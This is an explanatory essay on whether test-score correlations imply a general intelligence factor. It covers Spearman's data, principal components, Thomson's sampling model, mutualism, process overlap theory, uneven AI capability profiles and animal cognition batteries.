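# Evaluating uneven AI capability profiles without assuming a general factor

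## What a general factor is, and what an uneven profile is

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, even on tests that seem to have little in common. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a *general factor*, written g, which is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in test scores among the members of a population. Researchers have long disputed whether other animals have such a factor or a set of specialised abilities instead. The same question arises for AI systems. A system can seem to have a set of separate skills, because it can beat experts at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. But when researchers compare many systems, those that do well on one test mostly do well on the rest, which looks like a general factor.

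Both observations can be true at once, because a general factor describes how members of a population differ from one another, while unevenness describes a single system. Explaining why one can occur without the other takes a little statistics.

The data are a table of scores with one row per individual and one column per test. A *test battery* is the set of tests that all the individuals take. For AI models, the tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a typical score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats a collection of benchmarks as the battery and each released model as a test-taker, so the methods psychologists built for people apply to models with the same arithmetic.

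### Spearman's finding

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures the straight-line relationship between two columns of the table. It is positive if individuals who score above average on one test also tend to score above average on the other, and zero if the two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship. The calculation compares scores across individuals, so it can't be done for a single test-taker with one score per test.

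The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the founding result in 1904. Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, used the examination rankings of boys at a preparatory school, adjusted for age, together with a ranking of their musical talent and a test of how finely they could tell two tones apart. Thirty-three boys completed the tone test, and for his main figures on pitch he kept only the twenty-two who were taking music lessons. These are the correlations he observed:

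| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen are positive, and they average about 0.61. When every test in a battery correlates positively with every other across the individuals tested, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. Spearman's sample was tiny, but according to Krakauer, the pattern recurs across batteries, populations and cultures, and general factors from independently built batteries correlate with one another at above 0.95.

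Spearman was careful about what he concluded from such numbers. He noted in a footnote that the best musician in the school by no means ranked high intellectually. A correlation, he wrote, measures only a tendency, with a calculable number of exceptions. He also saw that a correlation can depend heavily on who is in the sample. Among thirty-six children at a village school, pitch discrimination and rated intelligence correlated at −0.25. The older children had higher ratings but were worse at telling pitches apart, and once he corrected for age and measurement error, the correlation became +0.41. He thought the data from that series were too noisy to support much else.

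### The one-factor model

Spearman's explanation was that each test draws to some extent on a common element and for the rest on something peculiar to itself. In modern notation, with every test rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1,

score on test i = wᵢ × g + eᵢ

Here g is the individual's general level, also scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The *loading* wᵢ is how strongly test i is related to the factor, and the remainder eᵢ covers everything else, from a specific skill to luck on the day. By assumption, the remainders are unrelated to g and to each other.

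From this it follows that two tests correlate at exactly the product of their loadings. For rescaled scores, the correlation is the average, over individuals, of one score times the other. Multiplying out gives four terms:

(w₁g + e₁)(w₂g + e₂) = w₁w₂g² + w₁ge₂ + w₂ge₁ + e₁e₂

The average of g² is its variance, which is 1. The other three terms average zero because the model assumes those quantities are uncorrelated. The correlation between the two tests is therefore w₁w₂. If their loadings are 0.8 and 0.5, they correlate at 0.40.

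After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put the loading of French at 0.92 and that of mathematics at 0.86. If the general factor alone linked the two, their correlation should be the product of these loadings, 0.79. The observed correlation was 0.67, or 0.78 after the same correction. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. Music had a loading of 0.70, so the factor accounted for about half its variance and something else accounted for the rest.

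The model can also be tested without estimating the loadings. For any four tests A, B, C and D, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D should equal the correlation of A with D times that of C with B, because both products contain the same four loadings. In Spearman's table, the products for classics, French, English and music are 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.423 and 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.422. With mathematics in place of music, they differ more, at 0.531 and 0.469.

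Spearman took the good fit as proof that a general intelligence exists. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, a chapter of statistics teaching notes, calls this inference logically fallacious because, although the model implies the equations, data can satisfy them even if the model is false. Correlations in larger test batteries later departed from the equations by more than sampling noise could explain, because some tests cluster. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors, such as verbal and visuospatial ability, with g above them to account for the correlations among those factors.

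Kovacs and Conway also distinguish two meanings of "explain". Statistically, g explains the positive manifold because the correlations between tests follow from each test's correlation with g. A psychological explanation would have to identify an actual process in the mind, and the factor model contains none. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes the cause of the correlations as still a mystery, and several candidate explanations don't involve any general ability.

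### What "variance explained" measures

Most claims about the strength of a general factor are stated as a percentage of "variance explained", usually calculated with a related technique, principal component analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The first component uses the weights that spread the individuals out as widely as possible, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Each later component does the same with the variation that remains. Shalizi stresses that this is pure algebra, which summarises any table of scores and assumes nothing about how they arose, whereas a factor model is a hypothesis that can be wrong.

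Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue, and dividing the first eigenvalue by K gives the share of the total variance that the first component explains.

When all K tests correlate at the same positive value r, the answer has a simple form. Symmetry gives every test the same weight. The plain sum of the scores has variance K + K(K − 1)r, one unit for each test plus r for each ordered pair of different tests. Equal weights whose squares add up to 1 divide that variance by K, which leaves an eigenvalue of 1 + (K − 1)r. The share explained is therefore

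(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With six tests and r = 0.3, one factor explains 42% of the variance. In Spearman's table, where the average correlation is much higher, it explains about 68%. Krakauer reports that the figure usually quoted for human batteries is 40–60%, and a six-test battery reaches the bottom of that range with correlations of only about 0.28. One factor can therefore explain 40% of the variance even when any two tests are largely independent, although that figure sounds like evidence of a dominant force in the mind.

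The percentage of variance explained by the first component also has a floor. With six uncorrelated tests, it is still 17%, because each test contributes a sixth of the total variance. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. When every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, the first component explains 65% of the variance of two tests but only 34% of the variance of twenty. Under the one-factor model, the factor accounts for exactly 30% of the variance in both cases. The first component explains twelve points more than that with six tests because it is a weighted sum of scores, and so includes some of the variance specific to each test.

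Real samples depart from the formula because, in a finite group, even unrelated tests correlate by chance. With twenty individuals and six unrelated tests, chance typically lifts the first eigenvalue well above 1.5, or more than a quarter of the variance. The old rule of thumb of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 therefore regularly keeps too many, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* points out.

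*Parallel analysis*, introduced by the psychologist John Horn in 1965, replaces the fixed cut-off with a comparison against random data of the same size. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes the common modern version. The analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, which keeps the scores on every test but breaks any link between tests, and then computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled table. Repeating this many times shows how large the first eigenvalue gets by chance. If the real one exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, the analyst keeps the first factor and tests the second, and so on until a factor fails. Horn's original version generated new random numbers and compared the real eigenvalues with the average eigenvalues of the random data, which is a more lenient test.

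The method can miss smaller factors in any battery with a strong positive manifold. Shuffling the data turns the variance from a very large first factor into noise, which raises the threshold that later factors must exceed. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing, and they name the overall-ability factor in educational testing as a typical cause. They subtract the first factor from the data before looking for the next. Without some such step, a one-factor result may only mean that the method missed the others because the first was so large.

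### A factor belongs to a population, a profile to an individual

All of these quantities come from differences between individuals. Borsboom and Dolan make this point in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006), which criticizes a theory that treated g as a problem-solving mechanism inside each person. They argue that g is a variable on which people differ, so a person has a level of g but no g mechanism. They compare it to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may contribute to differences in health, athletic ability and survival, and a statistician who could not weigh babies might infer a single factor from those outcomes. That inference could be correct even though birth weight is not a mechanism inside each person. They quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, who wrote that it "could never have been discovered with N = 1".

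Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* responds to Weinberger's objection that if a hidden variable causes test scores at all, it must do so within each individual. That objection is about causes, and it doesn't change the fact that a factor is computed across individuals.

There is direct evidence that the two levels differ in people. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) gave 101 young adults nine cognitive tasks on about a hundred days each, so they could correlate the tasks across days for each person as well as across people. The general factor was much weaker within persons than between them, and the pattern varied from one person to the next. Practice complicates the result, because by the end some of the tasks correlated less strongly with a standard intelligence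 test than at the start. Even so, there is little reason to expect the two levels to match, because some causes of differences between people, such as genes, do not change from day to day within a person.

A *capability profile* is the set of one system's levels on several abilities. Suppose four AI models take tests of mathematics and vision, and an evaluator expresses each result in human standard deviations, so that 0 is the human average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

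| Model | Mathematics | Vision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When one model scores higher than another in mathematics, it scores higher in vision by the same amount, so the correlation is 1 and a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet every model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at vision. Model D, for example, would outscore about 999 people in 1,000 at mathematics but is average at vision.

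The gap does not appear in the factor analysis because the analyst first rescales the scores. A correlation uses only each model's distance from the models' average on that test. The average is 1.5 in mathematics and −1.5 in vision, and once the analyst subtracts these, the two columns are identical. Any strength or weakness that all the models share disappears too. For people, the subtraction removes no information, because human norms already set the human average to zero on every test, which makes the average human profile flat by construction. When models are measured against human norms, their average can differ from zero and vary from test to test.

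Now take four other models.

| Model | Mathematics | Vision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| F | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second group, the correlation is zero. Each of the two components explains half the variance, which is the least a first component can explain with two tests, so there is no general factor. But this group is less uneven than the first. Its average profile is flat, at 0 for both abilities, and its average gap is 1, compared with 3 in the first group.

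A strong factor is still useful. In the first group, a model's vision score is always three points below its mathematics score, so the mathematics score predicts it exactly. But the factor would be just as strong if the difference were zero, so we can't work out the difference from the factor's strength.

People have uneven profiles too, so an index of unevenness has to compare a gap between scores with some measure of how large such gaps usually are. If two tests correlate at 0.3 and their scores are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one, the difference between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.2. A gap of one is therefore ordinary, while a gap of three or more, in either direction, occurs in roughly one person in ninety.

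How uneven a profile looks also depends on the choice of tests. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) construct two imaginary agents with the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks. One scores above zero on every task, while the other fails two tasks completely and looks like the specialist. Sorting the questions by difficulty and subject reverses these labels, because the apparent specialist reliably solves the easy questions and fails the hard ones, while the apparent generalist gets every question in one subject wrong. They also ask why a score of 0.75 on one task should count as the same level as 0.75 on another. Expressing scores in human standard deviations is one answer, though the resulting profile depends on which humans supplied the norms.

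### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The common word for uneven AI ability is *jagged*. It spread from a working paper that Harvard Business School released in September 2023 (Harvard D^3, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026) and *Organization Science* published in March 2026. In that paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave realistic consulting tasks to 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On eighteen tasks that the model could handle, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On one further task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer.

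Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the frontier jagged because tasks that seem about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The term has therefore had a human baseline from the start. Their experiment measured people working with a model, though, and a single task chosen in advance as one the model would fail can show that such tasks exist but not how common they are. Applied to the systems themselves, jaggedness is how uneven a capability profile is relative to a human baseline. By that standard, models A to D are equally jagged, although D scores three standard deviations above A on both tests.

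## How test scores can correlate without a general ability

We would expect a positive manifold if one quantity influenced every test, but psychologists have worked out at least three other ways to produce the same correlations without a general ability.

### A common cause

Spearman sometimes called the common element in his model "mental energy", according to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*. Jensen looked for it in how quickly or efficiently the brain processes information. On this view, g is a real property of a person and the test scores are its effects. If someone's g rose by one standard deviation, their score would rise by 0.8 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8, and by 0.5 on a test with a loading of 0.5. The two tests correlate because differences in g affect both.

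A common cause doesn't have to be a mental ability. In AI models, for example, scale or developer effort could play the same role.

### Sampling

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed with dice that overlap between tests is enough. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, let each die stand for a small mental element and the total of a set of dice stand for a test score. Two tests that count some of the same dice will correlate, because a high throw on a shared die raises both totals. If the tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and share s of them, the correlation is

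s / √(n₁n₂)

Two of his tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, so they should correlate at 5/√420, or 0.24.

Thomson designed ten such tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test, and none of the other 36 counted towards more than five. The design therefore had no general factor, yet it implied a positive correlation between every pair of tests. He and his students threw all the dice once for each of 36 imaginary boys, 5,220 throws in all, and applied Spearman's check for a general factor. The check compares the columns of the correlation table and gives a value of 1 when a general factor is present. Thomson's dice averaged 1.04; the value can exceed 1 because the formula corrects for sampling error. He calculated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers even to begin to distinguish his design from one with a real general factor.

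He warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, only that Spearman's calculations could not establish it. Spearman objected that Thomson had prearranged the overlaps, and Thomson agreed that they were not random. In his later theory, chance chose them. Suppose the mind has N independent elements that all vary equally, and that one test draws on a random share p of them and another on a random share q. The tests use pN and qN elements and on average have pqN in common, so the formula above gives an expected correlation of

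pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

If each test uses half of 100 elements, they share about 25, and the correlation is 25/50 = 0.5.

The correlation √(pq) equals √p times √q, so the square root of a test's share acts as its loading. Tests that use 64% and 25% of the elements have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 and correlate at 0.40, as they would if a common cause produced those loadings. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* ("bonds" was Thomson's word for the elements). A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different in how they explain the workings of the brain.

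Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman in *A Gaggle of g's*. He argues that if any element can help with any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has assumed g and divided it into parts. This is partly right, because a person's total over all the elements behaves statistically like g. But the elements are independent, so two people with the same total can be strong in quite different ones. The argument also doesn't apply to the 1916 design, in which no element contributed to more than half the tests.

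Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few elements and so have a low loading. They also noted that repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks seem to need nearly the same elements. Some tests that seem to have little in common, meanwhile, correlate strongly. A sampling theorist could choose the overlaps to fit these facts, but a theory with that much freedom would explain very little.

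### Mutual support

In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies let the child use memory more efficiently. They called this *mutualism* and borrowed the equations from ecology:

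dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is its rate of growth. The capacity Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach on its own, and aᵢ sets how quickly it gets there. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j supports ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Kᵢ and aᵢ differ from person to person, while Mᵢⱼ is the same for everyone.

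Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ gives the final level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

For two abilities that support each other equally, x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. Adding and subtracting these equations gives

x₁ + x₂ = (K₁ + K₂) / (1 − M)

x₁ − x₂ = (K₁ − K₂) / (1 + M)

With M = 0.5, support doubles the sum of a person's two abilities and shrinks the difference between them by a third. People then differ more from each other in overall level and less between their own two abilities, so the two abilities correlate positively.

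To find its size, solve for the two levels:

x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂) / (1 − M²)

x₂ = (K₂ + MK₁) / (1 − M²)

If the capacities are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 2M/(1 − M²)² and each has a variance of (1 + M²)/(1 − M²)². The correlation is therefore

2M / (1 + M²)

With M = 0.5, it is 1/1.25 = 0.8, although the capacities are unrelated. (M has to be below 1, or the abilities grow without limit.)

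Support of 0.5 is strong. With support of only 0.05, two abilities would correlate at just 0.10, but many such weak links together can produce much higher correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, uncorrelated capacities and every link between abilities set to 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. In a comparison run with no links, the capacities themselves correlated at 0.5, as they would with a common cause, and the eigenvalues were very similar to those from the first run.

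The links don't all have to be positive. When about a fifth of them were negative, the correlations varied more but the positive manifold remained. When the links were stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the simulation produced four narrower factors with a general factor above them. Psychologists find this same structure in human test batteries.

### Shared bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory*, published in 2016, keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but specifies which processes tests share. Each test question needs some processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some *executive processes*, which control attention by keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions or switching between tasks. No single process enters every question, but questions on all subjects draw on the executive group, so different tests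 overlap there.

Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, write the chance of a correct answer as a product. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = L(A − d₁) × L(S − d₂), where L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A is the person's combined level on the executive processes that the question needs, S is the same for the subject-specific processes, and d₁ and d₂ are the difficulties of the two parts. L turns each gap between level and difficulty into a probability. Someone whose levels just match both difficulties has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of success. If S rises by three units, the chance becomes 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%. Raising S further can't lift it above 50%, because the executive part is a bottleneck. Within each part, however, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another.

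Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, of which fifty were executive. A verbal or spatial question drew on about six executive processes and fourteen subject-specific ones, while a reasoning question drew on about fourteen executive and six subject-specific. A model with a general factor, g, at the top fitted the scores from nine tests well, and reasoning was the ability most closely tied to g, as it tends to be in real people. But each test had 100 questions, and each question drew a new sample of processes, so nearly all of the executive processes entered every test. The nine totals therefore reflected much the same sum of fifty processes, and this sum came close to being a general ability even though no single process was general.

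Data from real people support the theory less well. It predicts that several executive processes each contribute separately to g. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier datasets, only one executive measure did, a result they attribute largely to the methods of those studies. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, used data from 237 young adults. To isolate an executive process, they compared response times on harder and easier versions of a task, such as identifying the ink colour of a word that names a different colour and that of a neutral word. The resulting factors correlated with reasoning ability at between 0.02 and −0.22, where a negative sign means that faster people reasoned better. General speed correlated somewhat more strongly, at −0.17 to −0.36. Even if the theory is right that tests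 draw on overlapping processes, those processes may not be the ones it proposes.

### A factor as a summary and as a cause

Late in his career, Thomson suggested that a factor might be no more real than an index of the cost of living. Such an index is useful, but it rises because prices rise, and changing the index can't make bread cheaper.

Psychologists call a factor *reflective* if it causes the scores and *formative* if it is a summary built from them. Spearman's general factor, g, is reflective. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, argue that under mutualism g is an index with no causal role, so looking for its counterpart in the genes or the brain would be useless.

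In the mutualism model, a summary score can still reflect something real, because a weighted sum of a person's capacities predicts their overall performance well. But one person may score highly because of an exceptional memory, another because of strong language skills, and a third because none of their capacities is low. If g is a common cause, by contrast, people with the same level of g have the same amount of a single general ability.

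### What could tell the mechanisms apart

A correlation of 0.5 between two tests could come from loadings of 0.71 on a common cause, from two tests that each sample half the elements, or from abilities that support each other with a strength of about 0.27 (mutualism). Correlations among more tests can sometimes distinguish these explanations. For example, if each ability supports only its neighbours in a circle, no factor model gives the same correlations. But mutualism with equal links and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same correlations, so no sample, however large, could separate them, though other kinds of evidence might.

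One possible test is to improve a single ability and see what else changes. If g is a common cause, practising a specific skill should not change the other abilities. Process overlap theory predicts that better executive processes would improve scores on tests of every kind. Under mutualism, improving one ability should improve the others, but perhaps only slightly. In the simulation with sixteen abilities, adding one unit to one ability's capacity would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 units and each of the others by only 0.19. Practice that raised an ability's current level but not its capacity would have no lasting effect, because the final levels don't depend on where growth starts. A small or temporary improvement in the other abilities is therefore hard to interpret.

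Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that some working-memory training programmes improve people's general intelligence and others don't. It isn't always clear whether the training improves memory itself or teaches better strategies.

Data on development could also test mutualism, which implies that abilities are nearly unrelated in infancy. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of babies aged seven and twelve months in which test scores correlated much less than in older children. They accept that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for their model. But low correlations in babies could also mean that infant tests measure these abilities poorly, and the general factor also strengthened with age in their own simulation of a common cause. It never weakened in that simulation, whereas in their mutualism simulation with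 links of 0.05 it strengthened and then weakened. A review of more than fifty studies of children and adults found some that fitted each pattern and many that showed no pattern.

The third kind of evidence is brain damage, which sometimes destroys one ability and spares others. Jensen and Eysenck argued that sampling predicts broader losses, because each element serves many tests. A common cause allows selective losses if the damage doesn't affect g. Van der Maas and colleagues say mutualism allows them too, because abilities that needed each other while developing may work separately in an adult. But the support terms in their equations never switch off, so a permanent fall in one capacity would gradually lower all the others. To explain lasting selective damage, the model must also assume that support fades after childhood.

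### The case for a causal g

The best argument for a causal g is that general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, according to Krakauer. Spearman called this insensitivity to the choice of tests the indifference of the indicator. Tredoux thinks it is the central mystery, because vocabulary questions and abstract pattern puzzles look nothing alike yet both load heavily on g. If g only summarized the tests a psychologist chose, we might expect different tests to give different summaries.

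Close agreement between different test batteries follows from the positive manifold itself, whatever causes the manifold. Suppose two batteries have twenty tests each, every test has a variance of 1, and every test correlates at 0.5 with every other test in both batteries. Each battery's total then has a variance of 20 + 380 × 0.5 = 210, and the covariance between the totals is 400 × 0.5 = 200, so the totals correlate at 200/210, or 0.95. Sampling or mutualism could produce those correlations, just as a common cause could. The agreement does show that human abilities don't fall into separate clusters, because if they did, the choice of tests would matter a great deal.

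The factor also predicts school achievement, job performance, health and survival, and according to Burkart and colleagues it does so better than specific abilities alone. They regard this, together with its heritability and its links to brain structure, as good evidence that the statistical factor measures general intelligence in people, and they describe findings in rodents and primates as consistent with something similar. However, an index that sums unrelated abilities can also predict better than any one of them. Suppose that performance in a job depends equally on nine unrelated abilities and on nothing else. Each ability alone would correlate with performance at 0.33, while their sum would predict it perfectly.

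Mutualism can explain why g is heritable, because many unrelated genetic influences on separate capacities would be enough to make it so. It has more trouble explaining Jensen's finding that the tests with the highest g loadings also tend to be the most heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce that pattern only by letting the genetic influences on different capacities correlate, which they admit undermines the idea behind the model. These correlations could be small, between 0.01 and 0.09, so the pattern is evidence for a weak common cause at most. Other researchers have also criticised Jensen's method.

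The most direct support for a causal g would be a measurable variable that correlated perfectly with it. Van der Maas and colleagues say that finding one would be the best way to refute their model. Brain size correlates with intelligence in adults at only about 0.4. Working memory has a much higher average correlation with g, 0.72, and in some studies that correct for measurement error the two are indistinguishable. But Conway and colleagues argue that working memory is a collection of processes, in which case even a perfect correlation would not identify a single cause.

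## General ability and specialised modules in animals

Researchers who study people began with the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively, and looked for its cause. Those who study animals mostly began with behaviour so specialised that a general ability seemed unnecessary, and later asked whether animals' test scores also correlate. Both sides of the resulting dispute have tried to infer the structure of the mind from correlations between test scores.

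### Two hypotheses

A digging wasp measures the hole in which it will place a larva and its prey. If something interrupts the wasp partway through, it has to start the whole sequence again. The behaviour looks intelligent but is inflexible. Many biologists attribute such behaviour to a *module*, a cognitive mechanism specialised for one kind of problem.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the standard list of a module's properties in 1983. A module handles one kind of input, works fast, and runs automatically. Its output is simple, and the rest of the mind has little access to its workings. It develops reliably without explicit learning and has a fixed basis in the brain. Fodor also thought modules were *encapsulated*, meaning that other knowledge doesn't affect how they work. The usual example is an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured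 them. A mechanism counts as a module if it has these properties to an interesting degree, even if it doesn't have them fully.

Birds that store food are the best-known example of animals with a specialised ability. Natural selection can give them an excellent memory for places without making them better at anything else. Similarly, hyenas do as well as the larger monkeys and apes on social problems, but there is no evidence that they are unusually good at other kinds of problems.

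The alternative is that animals also have a general ability to learn, reason and solve new problems. Burkart and colleagues see its evolution as a puzzle. General ability seems to need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and it helps an animal survive only after the animal has learned something useful. A module can solve a recurring problem from the start, using little energy. Burkart and colleagues add that this argument isn't conclusive, because brains seem to gain new functions mostly by reusing existing tissue, and researchers have rarely found a separate piece of brain for each specialised behaviour.

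The two hypotheses seem to predict different correlations between tasks. If animals rely on a general ability, the same individuals should tend to do well on every task, whereas if individuals vary independently in each module, an animal's rank on one task should not predict its rank on another.

### Test batteries within one species

Burkart and colleagues list studies that gave at least three cognitive tasks to members of the same species. Most are of mice, and in most of those the first factor explains 30–40% of the variance. These are some of the results they report:

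| Animals | Number tested | Cognitive tasks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (2002) | 40 | 6 | 31% |
| Mice (2003, Locurto's group) | 60 | 6 | 19.4% |
| Mice (2003, Matzel's group) | 56 | 5 | 38% |
| Mice (2008) | 241 | 5 | 38% |
| Rhesus macaques (1997) | 30 | 6 | 48% |
| Bowerbirds (2011) | 21 | 6 | 27.5% |
| Bowerbirds (2013) | 11 | 6 | 44% |
| New Zealand robins (2015) | 16 | 6 | 34% |
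| Border collies (2016) | 68 | 6 | 17% |

The mouse figures look similar to the 40% typical of human batteries, but the mouse batteries are smaller, so weaker correlations can produce similar figures. With five tasks, an average correlation of only 0.13 to 0.25 produces 30–40%. With fifteen tests, as in a large human battery, 40% requires an average correlation of about 0.36.

Charles Locurto's group concluded in 2003 that their mice had no g. However, the group had analysed three control tests of activity and stress together with the cognitive tasks, and adding tests unrelated to a factor lowers the percentage of variance it explains. In 2006, the group found a factor that explained 28–34%, but only after removing the control tests. The border collies' 17% is also hard to compare with the other figures, because it comes from a hierarchical factor model, which usually gives a lower percentage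 than a principal component.

The general factor in mice has the most support from other kinds of evidence. In a study of 43 mice, it was unrelated to their senses, movement, physical characteristics or direct measures of fear. In other studies, mice that scored highly on it also did better on tests of attention, working memory and reasoning. In one experiment, training the working memory of mice raised their scores on the general factor, and the effect was smaller when the training demanded less attention. This is better evidence of a shared process than a correlation would be, because the training was an intervention.

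Critics say the tasks given to mice are too similar. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) calls them basically all spatial, and *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point. The criticism fits a 1998 battery in which mice had to escape from water in five different ways. It applies less to the battery used in most later studies, which also tests whether mice can learn to fear a signal and tell odours apart.

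#### Chimpanzees

Two large studies of chimpanzees reached opposite conclusions using versions of the same test, the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Some of its sixteen tasks are physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, and others are social, such as following someone's gaze. According to Burkart and colleagues, Esther Herrmann's group analysed fifteen of the tasks in 2010, using results from 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no g in either group. The chimpanzees' scores fitted two factors, one spatial and one that mixed physical and social tasks, while the children's scores fitted separate spatial, physical and social factors.

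In 2014, William Hopkins's group gave thirteen of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor that passed parallel analysis. Genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in it. The results held up when the group retested 86 of the animals two years later.

Herrmann's result for the children suggests that the method can miss a general factor, since human g is so well established. Human batteries rarely include social tasks. Some of these tasks also produced little variation between individuals, and a task that nearly everyone passes can't correlate strongly with anything. Alternatively, g may really be weaker at age two, as mutualism would predict.

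The two analyses also differed in that Herrmann's group decided in advance which tasks might belong together, while Hopkins's group sorted them by their correlations. Even the same correlations can support more than one description. Suppose four tasks each load 0.6 on one factor. On a second, uncorrelated factor, two of them load 0.4 and the other two load −0.4. Tasks in the same pair then correlate at 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and tasks in different pairs at 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

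An analyst can *rotate* the factors, which means describing the same data with a different set of axes. A rotation of 45 degrees gives each task a loading of 0.71 on one new factor and 0.14 on the other. The correlations stay the same, but two specialised factors replace the general one. Similarly, g seemed to be missing from the rotated solution for Hopkins's data but was present in the unrotated one. In a later analysis of those data, loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was almost unrelated to it.

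#### Tamarins and pigeons

Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave eleven tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. They found a general factor with loadings from 0.25 to 0.54, and no evidence of narrower factors. These loadings imply that the factor accounts for only about 13% of the variance on the average task, and that two tasks typically correlate at about 0.12.

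Banerjee and colleagues calculate each loading as the square root of a share of variance, so no loading could have been negative. Their observation that the plausible range for every loading lies above zero is therefore weaker evidence for a general factor than it seems. A better test was how well the factor predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task. Its predictions were right 64.5% of the time, excluding ties. Only about 2% of simulations with random scores did as well, so there probably was a general factor, though a weak one.

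*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) provides weaker evidence than its title suggests. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, switching to a new rule, remembering a colour and reacting quickly. The analysis of all four tasks produced two components of similar size, which explained 36% and 32% of the variance. When they left out reaction time, all the remaining measures loaded positively on the first component, which explained 44–45%.

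However, two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and learning pairs of pictures had a loading of only 0.16 to 0.25 on the first component and made up almost all of a second one. Flaim and Blaisdell had reason to doubt the reaction-time task, because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But even without that task, the result looks more like a factor for memory and flexibility than one for everything the birds did.

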